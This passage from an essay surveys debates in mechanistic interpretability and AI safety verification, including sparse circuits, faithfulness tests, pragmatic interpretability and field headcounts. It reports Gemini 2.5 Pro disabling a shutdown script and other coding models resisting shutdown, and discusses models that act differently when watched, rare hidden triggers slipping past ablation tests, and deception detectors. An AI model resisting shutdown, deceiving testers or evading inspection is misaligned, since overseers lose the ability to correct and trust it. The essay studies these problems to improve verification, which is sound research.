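The choice of average affects how demanding the test is. If researchers average a part's activity over examples of the task, they can leave useful information in a part they think they have removed. In the quotation-mark task, for instance, every example contains an unfinished string, so a part that detects unfinished strings would be frozen at a value that signals one, and the rest of the model could still use that signal. Gao's team averaged over all the model's training text, most of which is unrelated to the task, so less of this information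 remains.

Ablation tests which parts a model needs, but not whether those parts do what researchers say they do. A stricter method called causal scrubbing tests both by swapping values between texts. The explanation of the quotation-mark circuit implies that one neuron records only whether the opening mark is single or double. To check this, a researcher could run the model on a text that opens with a double mark, but replace the neuron's value with its value from an unrelated text that also opens with a double mark. If the explanation is right, the swap should make no difference. If the neuron also carries something else that the model uses, such as how long ago the string began, the swap will bring in false information and performance will fall.

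The researcher does the same for every part of the proposed circuit. For each part that is irrelevant according to the explanation, the researcher swaps in a value from a randomly chosen text. The explanation passes only if the model still performs well with all these swaps made at once.

### From two dozen attention heads to seven channels

Gao's evidence of progress is a comparison with a well-known circuit from 2022. Researchers had studied how the small version of GPT-2 finishes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the indirect object, Mary. Their circuit contained over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels for carrying information, or more than 1,500 channels in total. They didn't try to explain the layers of neurons between the heads.

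Gao estimates that the sparse models' circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. One circuit tracks whether a Python variable holds a set or a string. It copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines the variable, then uses the name to look up the type when the variable appears again. It uses seven channels in two attention heads.

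The comparison shows that explanations have become much simpler and the tests somewhat stricter. But the 2022 researchers explained an existing model trained for capability, while Gao's team trained models to have simple circuits. In another post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says that such models are very expensive to train and that he accepts this because their circuits are so clean. The team also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

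A safety inspector needs to understand the models that companies deploy. Gao's team has tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal activity at each layer, so that the sparse model can serve as a readable substitute for the ordinary one. The results are preliminary, but Gao guesses that the method can be extended to existing models. He also suggests working up to larger models, starting with a fully interpretable version of GPT-1 and using what researchers learn from it to build an interpretable GPT-2.

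### A score of zero

According to Gao, every existing interpretability technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures that researchers can devise. Researchers therefore use weaker measures to tell whether they are improving, and he thinks progress means doing well on increasingly strong ones.

One of Gao's proposed tests shows how an explanation that sounds right could score so badly. It starts with written descriptions of when a network's features are active. Someone who sees only the descriptions predicts how active the features will be on new text, and the researchers replace the real values in the network with those predictions. If the descriptions are good enough, the model should work as well as before. But descriptions that are mostly right still leave small errors in the predicted values for each feature, and these can add up until the model is useless.

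Gao finds the zeros encouraging because they mean that the field has plenty of room to improve and can measure its progress. This is a fair answer to people who say that interpretability has no standards. It is less convincing as a reply to the streetlight critique, because the results that make the field so legible are the ones that pass its weaker tests.

Gao also describes an incentive problem, which is the same kind of selection that Wentworth described. A researcher who works for a year to meet a stricter standard may end up with a circuit that looks no more impressive than the last one, and nobody wants to write a paper about that. Gao thinks the field should solve this by valuing rigour more, but asking people to value something different is a rather weak remedy. If funders and reviewers reward striking circuits, the field could accumulate results for years without becoming much better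 at verification.

However, the checks do sometimes work. Gao's team released its models, circuits and code. About three months later, Jacob Drori (2026) reported in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* that he had replicated the main results but found evidence that the circuits didn't match the models' "true computations". Critics of Wentworth's diagnosis or Soares's sharp left turn can't run a comparable test. Drori's result counts against the sparse circuits, but it supports the view that interpretability produces claims other people can test.

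It also suggests that a circuit can pass an ablation test and still be the wrong explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two senses of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's, layer by layer. A child who works out 25 × 16 by long multiplication and one who changes it to 100 × 4 both get 400, but a description of the first child's method would be wrong for the second.

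For safety, the intermediate steps matter most, because a model that first checks whether anyone is watching could give the same answers in tests as an honest one.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a related failure in a popular tool for tracing circuits. In a toy model whose computation the researchers already knew, the tool could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts. Its explanation then matched the model's behaviour but misrepresented how the model worked.

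The toy result does little to weaken Lindsey and colleagues' finding about Dallas and Texas, which came from the same kind of tool, because the tool did reveal the intermediate step. The toy result is more worrying when researchers look for a step and don't find one. A tool that tends to show several steps as one could miss the step where a model checks whether it is being tested, so not finding that step would be poor evidence that the model doesn't check.

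### Once in a million inputs

Even a good faithfulness test can miss a rare danger. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a million and testers try 100,000 random inputs. They have about a 90% chance of never seeing the misbehaviour (0.999999^100,000). They would need about three million inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the model answered a billion requests a day after release, it would misbehave about a thousand times a day.

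Researchers who test an explanation of the model on the same 100,000 inputs are in the same position. If their explanation is exactly right on ordinary inputs and completely wrong on those that trigger the misbehaviour, its average faithfulness over all inputs is 99.9999%, and it has a 90% chance of a perfect score on the sample. This is possible because faithfulness, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it, is relative to a particular distribution of data.

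Ablation may even remove the evidence. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 on ordinary inputs and 10 on the trigger. Its average is 0.00001, so freezing it at that value barely changes the model's performance on the sample. A search for the smallest circuit that can do the task will leave the neuron out. The resulting diagram could pass the tests for necessity and sufficiency while omitting the part that makes the model dangerous.

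An internal method does better than behavioural testing only if it provides information about untested inputs. Gao and colleagues got such information from the bracket-counting circuit and used it to find the failure on long lists without a random search.

Researchers can also examine a network's connections, which exist whether or not a test input uses them. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. A researcher could in principle go through the other 32 and ask what input would make each one matter. An ordinary network, with no weights set to zero, would have far more connections to check, and each would be harder to interpret.

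Most work on circuits doesn't try to explain these leftovers. Gao admits that neurons and connections picked at random from his sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team isolated. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) addresses this problem by testing whether researchers can understand individual weights across all the training data rather than on a single task. This is closer to what verifying safety requires, although a dangerous trigger may not appear in the training data either.

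An internal method could improve safety a lot even if it didn't find the trigger on its own or prove anything about the rest of the network. If the method helped testers choose inputs so well that one in a thousand set off the misbehaviour, they would need about 3,000 tests instead of three million.

### Hidden structure anywhere in the network

Certainty would take much more. One reader of Gao's essay argued, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott do, that no person could hold all the detail of an AI system in mind. Gao might answer that researchers only need to be able to answer any particular question, given enough time. The reader replied that to answer even one question perfectly, researchers would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the network makes the answer wrong.

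This is a strong objection to any promise to prove a model safe. Someone who wants to be certain that a model will never sabotage a safety test can't stop after finding the circuit that makes it cooperate, because another circuit might take over under conditions nobody has considered. Gao himself says full understanding may not be possible.

The reader then considered a weaker claim, that well-supported explanations could at least make answers much more reliable than other methods do. They had once been more optimistic about this. But networks often compensate when researchers remove a part, and some attention heads lower the probability of the answer that the rest of the network supports. The effect of removing a part can therefore be a poor guide to what it normally does. The reader also wondered why anyone would still call this weaker aim ambitious.

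The question is fair, but the weaker aim is enough for much of the verification argument. Inspectors of bridges and aircraft accept evidence that falls short of proof, and the calculation about 3,000 tests shows how incomplete understanding could make inspection far more effective. The objection means that a finished circuit diagram can't be described as a guarantee, but inspectors could still use the diagram to decide what to test next.

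The reader seemed to agree about the practical consequences. They liked most of the ambitious research, wanted it to continue alongside other approaches, and thought much of it more likely to carry over to very different AI systems. Another participant argued that a programme should count as promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if its present results seem very limited.

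### A paradigm in crisis, or no good paradigm

The verification argument assumes that interpretability is a normal science or is becoming one. Lee Sharkey, first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, thinks the field has had a paradigm from the beginning. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), he argues that it inherited almost all its concepts and methods from neuroscience and earlier research on neural networks. Neuroscientists already believed that patterns of activity represent things, and they already burned, cooled or stimulated parts of the brain to test what those parts do. Sharkey considers this inheritance only partly helpful, because computational neuroscience hasn't made a huge amount of progress.

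He describes two waves of research within this paradigm. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, a researcher could contribute just by showing that a network contained some interesting structure. That approach became difficult because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The second wave began around 2022 with the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons, and researchers adopted sparse autoencoders to separate the features.

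Sharkey thinks this second wave has entered what Kuhn called a crisis, when unsolved problems pile up and researchers start to question their basic assumptions. Researchers still have no satisfactory definition of a feature. A small autoencoder misses some features, while a larger one may split a feature the small one found into several narrower features. Results on practical tasks have been mixed, and he thinks a disappointing set in 2025 was the last straw for many people.

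These problems affect verification. If a law required companies to check every feature of a model for deception, two inspectors using autoencoders of different sizes would produce different lists of features, with no agreed way to decide which was right. A crisis can be healthy for a science, but it is a bad time to base safety certification on the science's units of measurement.

Sharkey's own proposal, parameter decomposition, would help with part of this. It splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, with each component ideally doing one job. The components leave out none of the weights, whereas an autoencoder can fail to capture some of a network's activity. This appeals to people worried about hidden structure. But a commenter asked what would happen if researchers explained most of the components and were left with one big one that they couldn't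 explain. Dangerous behaviour could still be in that component, even though the components account for every weight. Sharkey says the existing methods aren't yet scalable or robust enough to show that the approach works in practice.

Adam Shai agreed with much of the post but suspected that people who call interpretability pre-paradigmatic usually mean that it has no good paradigm. Someone else went further, saying that there is no remotely satisfactory paradigm for starting work on the parts of the field that really matter. Sharkey was unsure whether the disagreement much affected what researchers should do, and acknowledged that interpretability could look pre-paradigmatic to someone who sees it as a branch of machine learning.

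The methods the field has agreed on matter more than which label is right. Another commenter complained that interpretability researchers had ignored older work on explaining machine-learning models and then repeated its mistakes. The failures of sparse autoencoders didn't surprise this commenter, who was more troubled by how long it took for anyone to point them out. The quick response to the sparse-circuits paper suggests that the field may be getting better at this, though one example isn't enough to establish that.

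The same commenter mentioned a 2017 study by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor running old video games. When they removed transistors one at a time, they found some that only one game seemed to need. Engineers know that each transistor performs a simple operation unrelated to any particular game, but a neuroscientist might have concluded from this result that those transistors were specialised for that game. Everyone in a field could accept and replicate such an experiment and still misunderstand the machine.

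### Discovery and safe machines

One participant in a discussion of alignment thought that researchers had overrated Kuhn's scheme as a guide, compared with the history of complex engineering projects such as the Apollo programme. Kuhn wrote mostly about sciences of discovery, where rival schools can disagree about what counts as progress. People in AI safety largely agree that they want a superintelligent system that is good for humanity, but are confused about how to get one. The participant also noted that Kuhn's ideas have little clear empirical support beyond his own case studies.

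Engineers still need shared standards, which is the practical core of the verification argument, but this objection implies that those standards should be based on how a system could fail. Scientists who want to discover how networks work can reasonably choose measures that reward a simple and complete explanation. But someone certifying an aircraft engine first works out how it could fail, then which measurements would give warning. A similar test for an AI model might be to plant a rare trigger for bad behaviour and see how often inspectors who don't know the trigger can find it.

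Others in these discussions worry that alignment researchers could settle on a paradigm too early, and that it would be modelled on natural science and pay too little attention to practical use. This risk is especially high in interpretability because its experiments are already easy to share and repeat. The participant who preferred the Apollo comparison still thought Kuhn's account fits interpretability better than it fits the rest of alignment, because interpretability researchers have real systems to experiment on.

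The ambitious version of the project also assumes what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise beyond their training data. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. If the most capable models reason with concepts that no person can follow, researchers could agree on every method and measure and still be unable to explain the behaviour that an inspector most needs to check.

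## The proposal to keep the skills and judge the work by safety tasks

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to aim for the near-complete understanding of networks that Gao still hopes for. In December 2025, a few days before Gao published his defence of that aim, the team announced that it had abandoned the goal. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* agrees with critics that progress towards the goal has been disappointing, but advises researchers to choose different projects instead of leaving the field.

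The team's alternative is pragmatic interpretability, which means using any method that works on safety problems in current models and judging it by results on tasks. Mechanistic interpretability, as the team defines it, uses a model's internals to explain its behaviour. The team now also accepts work that does only one of these things, such as explaining a model's behaviour by reading its written reasoning, or using a probe to flag dangerous requests without explaining anything. Nanda and his colleagues admit that this is no longer really mechanistic interpretability, but they don't think the label matters and care instead about where people with these skills can do the most good.

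### From a safety goal to a task

A project begins with a theory of impact, which the researcher uses to pick a goal that would make advanced AI safer, such as stopping future models from behaving differently in tests. The team calls this goal a North Star. Nobody can work on it directly, because the models it concerns don't exist yet, so the researcher also needs a proxy task with a measurable outcome on today's models. A proxy task is good enough if success at it would make the researcher more confident of progress towards the goal.

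Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang carried out one such project at MATS under the team's supervision. They wanted more control over fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. Fine-tuning data often contain misleading cues, which accompany the right answer but aren't the reason for it. Developers can usually edit the data to remove these cues, but a very capable model may notice hints that it is in training, and developers can't realistically remove all of those.

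Suppose developers train a model to report its own mistakes, and every example contains some sign that it is only an exercise. The model could learn to report its mistakes always, or only during exercises. Both behaviors fit every example, so the data don't favor the one the developers want. If even a tenth of the examples lacked the sign, the second behavior would fail on those, and training would push the model away from it.

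Casademunt and Juang's proxy task was therefore demanding. Every training example contained a misleading cue, and they had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. They tried several datasets, and several of their ideas failed, including blocking training updates in the direction of the unwanted concept. Eventually they found the directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the unwanted concepts and removed them during training, so the model had to find another way to fit the data. The method could also prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.

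The researchers needed to understand very little of the network to do this. But they had chosen the data, so they knew there was a cue to look for. Developers may not know that their model has picked up on some subtle sign of training, and a method for blocking unwanted concepts won't help them until they do.

### Two weeks of curiosity

Researchers can also start by exploring, as long as they set a time limit. The team advises them to begin with something likely to matter, such as a real case of bad behaviour, and follow their curiosity for about two weeks. Then they should look for a task that would show whether they have found anything. If they can't find one, they may extend the time once. After that, they should move on.

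Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, also at MATS, began by comparing a model trained to reason step by step with the model it was built from. The two models' predictions differed mostly in a few places, especially at the start of sentences beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its earlier steps. When the original model had to continue from "Wait", it backtracked fairly well. The researchers guessed that it could already backtrack but was bad at picking when to do so. To test this, they had the original model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They thought of this test only after they had the idea, an order the team considers perfectly acceptable.

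Researchers should try the simplest methods first in any project. The team followed this rule when investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The behavior looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they investigated no further. Another group later found that some coding models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

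The case supports Segerie's claim that other methods often do the same job better. A team of interpretability specialists explained an alarming behaviour without looking inside the model.

### What the team concedes

In the post, Google DeepMind makes several admissions that support the critique. It says that interpretability researchers, including its own team, are strongly biased towards exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques, and often choose their methods badly as a result. It expects curiosity-driven science to be over-represented relative to its value, because many researchers find it the most appealing. It also says that researchers can easily do work that makes no real progress.

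Nanda was blunter about the team's record in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement. He said he learned little in the first half of 2024, when his team was improving sparse autoencoders on a measure of how well they reproduced a model's activity. He said the team learned much more once it asked what the autoencoders were useful for.

These admissions support the causal claim in the streetlight critique, but the cause differs from Wentworth's. He describes people drifting towards easy problems, while the team describes researchers drawn to intellectually satisfying work, which can be very hard. Perhaps both are true of the field, since a researcher can choose a difficult goal for its appeal and then a convenient metric to improve.

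The team is less sure that too many people work on ambitious interpretability. It finds this hard to judge because complete reverse-engineering is often discussed, but it is less clear how much of it researchers do. The team doesn't want the ambitious work to stop, and would be pleased if a complicated method proved useful on a task.

A company's interpretability team might also have an interest in reaching this conclusion, as Wentworth's story about Sam suggests. The team denies trying to prove itself useful to Google and says it has a lot of autonomy. More persuasively, it points out that people outside AI companies, including Stephen Casper, had already argued for much the same approach.

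### Galileo and the glassmakers

David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, defended curiosity-driven research in a reply a few days later, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). He compares pragmatic interpretability to glassmaking in Venice around 1600, when craftsmen had learned to make extremely useful spectacles from their finest glass. Galileo then made a telescope with Venetian glass, and the city's senators doubled his salary after he showed them ships that were still hours away. He later pointed the telescope at the sky, with no such practical purpose, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

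Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because people can now take apart a second example of intelligence and ask what thinking is. He wants researchers to pursue such questions even without a practical reason.

A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he was already working on the great questions of his day and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and rewrote a paragraph. The corrected story is much closer to the team's advice to explore where something important is likely to turn up. Another reader suggested that Galileo was curious about Jupiter partly because he could at last hope for definite answers, which would mean that curiosity also depends partly on tractability.

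The example also has the same weakness as Gao's appeal to GPT-2, since Bau chose it knowing what Galileo would see. But the team concedes that undirected research may well produce the most important insights and that some part of the field should do it, though its members disagree about how much there should be. It defends the time limit mainly as a way to make people notice when they are stuck.

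A better argument against strict time limits comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the work the team most admires. In that audit, Jack Lindsey's team used a simple steering vector to reduce the model's evaluation awareness. The project began when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful before that. Another project he supervised, on what makes a chatbot act like an assistant, ran for a month or two without a clear goal before it found anything.

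Nanda's team accepts that setting tasks from the beginning might have ruined the assistant project. But the team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and is among the first to examine each new model, so the group is likely to find something interesting wherever it looks. Most researchers have neither advantage. This is a reasonable defence of the advice for beginners, but it means that the procedure guards against wasted effort and doesn't describe how the best results come about.

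### Ngo and Shah on incremental progress

In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, Richard Ngo objected to the reasoning behind the whole procedure. He thinks that asking which project will have the most impact, or bring benefits within ten years, steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

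Ngo also made a wider complaint, which he later said was not mainly about pragmatic interpretability. He thought a generation of safety researchers had become "marginalist", and everyone seemed to him to have given up on solving the alignment problem. They tested models for dangerous abilities, made forecasts and staged alarming demonstrations, and most of the field seemed to be trying to produce a really persuasive memo for politicians. Pragmatic interpretability looked to him like a more principled step in the same direction.

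Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety of advanced AI, answered that many people believe marginal improvements can reduce the risk a great deal. He argued that the vast majority of progress happens this way, so anyone who thinks marginal improvements could be enough should lean towards them. In his view, monitoring models' written reasoning or interpreting how they reason could each prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure beforehand that the problem was solved.

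Ngo then withdrew the word "marginalist" because it had mixed up two complaints, one about work that helps mainly by influencing politics, and another about work that does try to make models more aligned, but through engineering. He wanted more science, meaning research that might explain something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance. In his view, ambitious interpretability had been trying to do science, while pragmatic interpretability is nominally engineering and may turn into persuasion. For example, a project to stop models acting differently in tests could help fix the models, or it could end up as a way of collecting evidence for company leaders. He apologised for implying that pragmatic interpretability was a typical case of giving up.

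Shah said his argument still held with "engineering" in place of "marginalist", and noted that Ngo's engineering includes much of what academics call science. Ngo accepted this but corrected Shah's account of his position. He puts the chance of doom below 50%, and doesn't think everyone will die unless somebody understands intelligence from first principles. He thinks a contribution has to be principled to be robustly good, and that engineering would need luck to reduce the risk and can easily do harm. Interpretability and the theory of rational agents were about the only parts of AI safety he was confident were good.

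Shah thought this an odd combination of views. He argued that in a complicated situation that could go either way, many things should be able to improve the odds. Work that doubles the odds of a good outcome raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 1% chance only to 2% and a 99% chance only to 99.5%. So someone who thinks the outcome is uncertain should expect ordinary improvements to matter more than someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed would.

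Shah allowed for exceptions if the future is almost certain to be fine or almost certain to be terrible and nobody knows which, or if people can't tell which actions help. He doubted that many people believe either, but Ngo comes fairly close to the second, since he says he can't tell whether most safety work does good, does harm or makes no difference. Shah thinks any part of the field has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he expects the total effect to be clearly positive. By the end, Ngo thought they had both been arguing against exaggerated versions of each other's positions, and Shah was still unsure exactly what Ngo believed.

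They didn't settle the disagreement, but it is narrower than it first seemed. Shah's argument works if researchers can usually recognise a real improvement and if the dangerous problems appear early enough to practise on. In his interview with Wiblin, recorded the same week, Shah said he expects people to see the problems coming and that researchers can already work on the underlying challenges. *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that his team usually plans between three months and five years ahead, and that its goal isn't "Know how to align ASI [artificial superintelligence], or else do nothing". Someone who expects Soares's sharp left turn would reject the premise that today's models are good practice.

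Another commenter questioned Ngo's faith in curiosity, arguing that curiosity had driven most of the AI progress that created the danger. Ngo replied that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that the field put this aside when it began to optimise more legible measures of success. He admitted that such stories are easy to construct afterwards. If his account is right, it is also a warning about proxy tasks, because they too are legible measures of success.

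### When the task and the goal come apart

A proxy task is a newly built lamp, and researchers may stay under it after it has stopped showing them anything useful. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The team raises the problem itself, and its own examples show how success could mislead:

| Goal for future models | Task on current models | How success could mislead |
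|---|---|---|
| Find a model's hidden goals | Researchers plant a goal in a model, and colleagues who don't know it try to find it | The colleagues may find it by searching the training data for suspicious documents |
| Stop models acting differently in tests | Suppress this difference in a current model | The intervention may itself cause the behaviour it seems to reveal |
| Detect deception | Catch current models lying, for example about having faked a test | The detector may catch only models that write down that they are going to lie |

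If 95 of the 100 lies in a benchmark came with such an admission, the detector in the last row would score 95%, but it would catch no lies from a model that never wrote such admissions.

Google DeepMind advises researchers to keep asking how their task could diverge from the goal, to test on different data, and to change the task when it stops being informative. One reviewer argued in April 2026 that this is a good habit but gives researchers no way to recognise when that has happened, which seems right. The team's better defence is that its previous measure of progress, lower reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders, had no clear connection to any safety goal in the first place.

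A proxy can also stop being useful because models change. One of the team's favourite simple methods is to write the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. A commenter who supported the new approach expected smarter models to recognise this trick, and suggested testing methods on models that researchers have trained to watch for it. The team replied that such a model can test the one thing it was designed for, but that free exploration of artificial models often turns up quirks that don't generalise. Researchers therefore have to choose between realistic models that lack the dangerous abilities and artificial ones that have them in an unrealistic form.

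### Two scoreboards

The essay on *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to making interpretability researchers compete with people who don't try to understand the model. It concludes that pragmatic interpretability may fail both as science and as engineering. Its author imagines separate scoreboards for understanding a model and for changing its behaviour, and fears that over time only the second will count.

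The essay's example is a tool in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words. Nobody can trace which part of the activity produced which part of the description, so the tool explains little about the mechanism. The describing model can also invent thoughts the other model didn't have, which makes the tool risky as a monitor. The author thinks researchers should commit either to understanding how models work or to improving measured performance on safety tasks.

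But the team advises researchers to try a better prompt first and look inside the model only if that fails. It also judges new methods by whether they beat simpler ones, and new explanations by whether they lead to surprising predictions that come true. Finding a planted goal is itself a test of understanding. The trap is therefore mostly a danger for people who insist on interpretability tools and also want credit for practical results.

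At least some researchers still judge whether a finding is true separately from whether it helps with safety. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) does this for a study of where models store intermediate results, assessing the scientific claim and the tool's usefulness in safety audits separately. It calls the scientific claim by far the most interesting. The essay's long-term worry is harder to answer, because a method that needs five years to become competitive will lose most comparisons before then. The team accepts that some research needs longer than two weeks, but it has no rule for deciding which.

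### Training an assistant to do the interpreting

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post from the same month, takes a position between the two camps by proposing to train an AI assistant to do the interpreting. Like the pragmatists, it argues that research needs measurable tasks. Like Gao, it argues that networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones, and that a good explanation has to reflect this. But it describes the ambitious programme as indirect and possibly impossible for people to complete.

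The assistant learns from a task that it can't do well without knowing something about the network's internals, such as predicting what the network will do from its internal activity. In the post's example, one part of the assistant compresses this activity into a short list of concepts. A second part answers people's questions about the network using only this list, so a person can inspect what the answers are based on. Developers can also improve the assistant by giving it more data and computing power, which they can't do as easily with a human researcher.

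This could remove much of the work that makes interpretability slow. It is less certain that the assistant would understand the network. The post assumes it would, given enough data and a large enough model, but training on ordinary text would probably teach an assistant little about a mechanism that acts once in a million inputs. The second part could also draw a wrong conclusion from an accurate list. Someone would still have to check the assistant's answers, probably with proxy tasks much like Nanda's.

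### Important or tractable

Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that Google DeepMind has kept to the pragmatic approach. The interpretability team helped add probes against misuse to the company's products, investigated whether suspicious behaviour had a malign cause, and built AI agents that tell safety researchers how a change in training has altered a model. Shah and Farquhar also have the impression that the team's change of strategy significantly influenced interpretability research elsewhere.

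The team has started doing different work, which is a good answer to part of the value claim that different work would matter more for safety. Its procedure requires researchers to say how a project would help and when they would drop it, which is more than Bob's funders asked of him. But the team looks only for important problems that suit people who already have an interpretability researcher's skills. Its advice is sensible for them, though it doesn't show that a newcomer should acquire those skills instead of going into governance. One reader of the post thought that short timelines were a reason for even interpretability researchers to consider activism and policy.

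The team does not dispute that people choose the field because it is tractable, legible and good for careers. It accepts that researchers' tastes and incentives distort what they work on, and asks them to resist this. Its procedure may even make the field more attractive, because funders and employers can easily recognise a project with a clear task and an answer within weeks.

The proposal also deliberately postpones some problems. When the available proxy tasks are very poor, the team usually advises waiting until models improve. Its example in 2025 was detecting deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words, a problem it called extremely important but too uncertain to study productively. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar could report work on the transparency of DiffusionGemma, which generates text differently from most language models, as preparation for such systems. Waiting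 seems to have been reasonable in that case.

They are less hopeful about testing whether a model is aligned when it may be trying to deceive its testers, and write that projects on evaluating alignment are usually important or tractable "but not both". They have worked on the tractable ones anyway, including tests that place a model in realistic situations where it could sabotage its developers' work. They think these tests may catch early schemers but probably not very competent ones.

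## Evidence on why researchers choose interpretability

Wentworth explained how a field could fill up with people working on easy problems, but he had few figures to show that this had happened. Segerie gave some for interpretability in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He reported that in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, an advanced AI safety course, were on interpretability. Apart Research, which runs short research contests called hackathons, drew 3.12 times as many participants to those on interpretability as to those on other subjects. Segerie had also seen every student at three ML4Good bootcamps in a row leave with interpretability as their main interest.

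The ARENA result is too lopsided to be luck, but what drew the class to interpretability can't be identified from the count. If each project independently had an even chance of being about interpretability, 14 or more out of 16 would come up about once in 480 courses. The students didn't choose independently, though. They had the same teachers, they talked to one another, and people often finish a course with a project that uses what they have just learned.

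Courses and hackathons also favour subjects like interpretability that suit short projects, so someone planning a career in governance or theory might still enter an interpretability hackathon. Segerie's figures therefore probably overstate how many newcomers went on to work in the field. He was less confident that experienced researchers were too concentrated in interpretability. Conjecture and Redwood Research had partly moved away from it, while Apollo Research, DeepMind and OpenAI had new teams working on it.

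Segerie reports in a footnote that he organised two hackathons on spurious correlations, where a model relies on a misleading cue. He strongly encouraged participants to use interpretability, but nobody did. He admits that this is weak evidence, but it suggests that interpretability attracted newcomers more as a subject to study than as a tool for fixing a particular fault.

### Headcounts in 2025

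*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 600 full-time researchers. It assigns each organisation to a single subject. The organisations assigned to interpretability have 122 people, about a fifth of the total. Three organisations that mainly test models, METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, have 100 in total. Organisations working on agent foundations, the theory of rational agents, have eight.

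The interpretability figure is very rough because each organization gets a single label. Anthropic accounts for 40 of the 122 people, but Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 13 safety teams there, and only one is called Interpretability. If all 40 belonged elsewhere, the field's share would fall to 14%. The analysis also leaves out some interpretability researchers, because it puts Google DeepMind's 30 people, including Nanda's team, under miscellaneous research. The numbers are informed guesses from staff pages, LinkedIn and publications. Based on how much earlier estimates had since risen, one commenter suggested that the true total might be one and a half to two times as large.

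Arb Research made separate estimates for each area of research, again in full-time equivalents:

| Area | Estimated researchers |
|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 |
| Sparse autoencoders and related tools | 50–100 |
| Monitoring concepts inside a model | 50–100 |
| Steering vectors and similar methods | 20–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| Extracting knowledge that a model doesn't report | 20–40 |
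| Testing models' capabilities | 100 or more |
| Attacking models to find failures | 100 or more |
| Monitoring written reasoning | 10–100 |
| AI control (getting safe work from a model that may be hostile) | 5–50 |
| Natural abstractions, Wentworth's own subject | 1–10 |

Adding these figures together could overstate the total, because one person can count towards several areas. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. The figure for pragmatic interpretability seems especially unreliable, since the review gives the same range and the same ten names for a category called "other interpretability".

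The review also mostly captures what its authors call "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that people can already write papers about, so it probably undercounts the theoretical research that critics consider neglected. Even so, the lowest estimate for reverse-engineering is ten times the highest for natural abstractions, and only a very large undercount could explain that gap.

In Wentworth's story, Alice gives up on getting a system to report what it knows, but between 20 and 40 people now use interpretability to work on this problem, mostly by trying to read a model's knowledge from its internal activity. Arb Research lists nine pieces of work on it from the year, compared with six on debate, which Bob chose. Only one to ten people work on a mathematical programme that grew partly out of the same problem. Researchers seem willing to take on Alice's problem once it has an experimental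 version. Wentworth could reply that the experimental version leaves out the hard part, as he thinks Carol's simplification did.

Funding is harder to trace, as Arb Research names funders but doesn't collate funding figures. It describes the funders of sparse autoencoders as "everyone, roughly" and those of capability tests as "basically everyone". It also lists a call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, which offered $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety research. This evidence doesn't show whether funders treat interpretability more generously than other areas. A direct test of Wentworth's model would have to compare how often funders renew grants in different areas.

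### Five explanations

Critics usually explain the field's popularity by its tractability and career benefits, but there are other possibilities, and each predicts something different:

| Why people might choose interpretability | What one would then expect |
|---|---|
| It is easy to enter | Newcomers crowd into it more than experienced researchers do, and go elsewhere when other areas become easier |
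| It helps their careers | Interest follows the number of jobs and the odds of getting one |
| They think it matters for safety | People leave when results disappoint or somebody shows them a better option |
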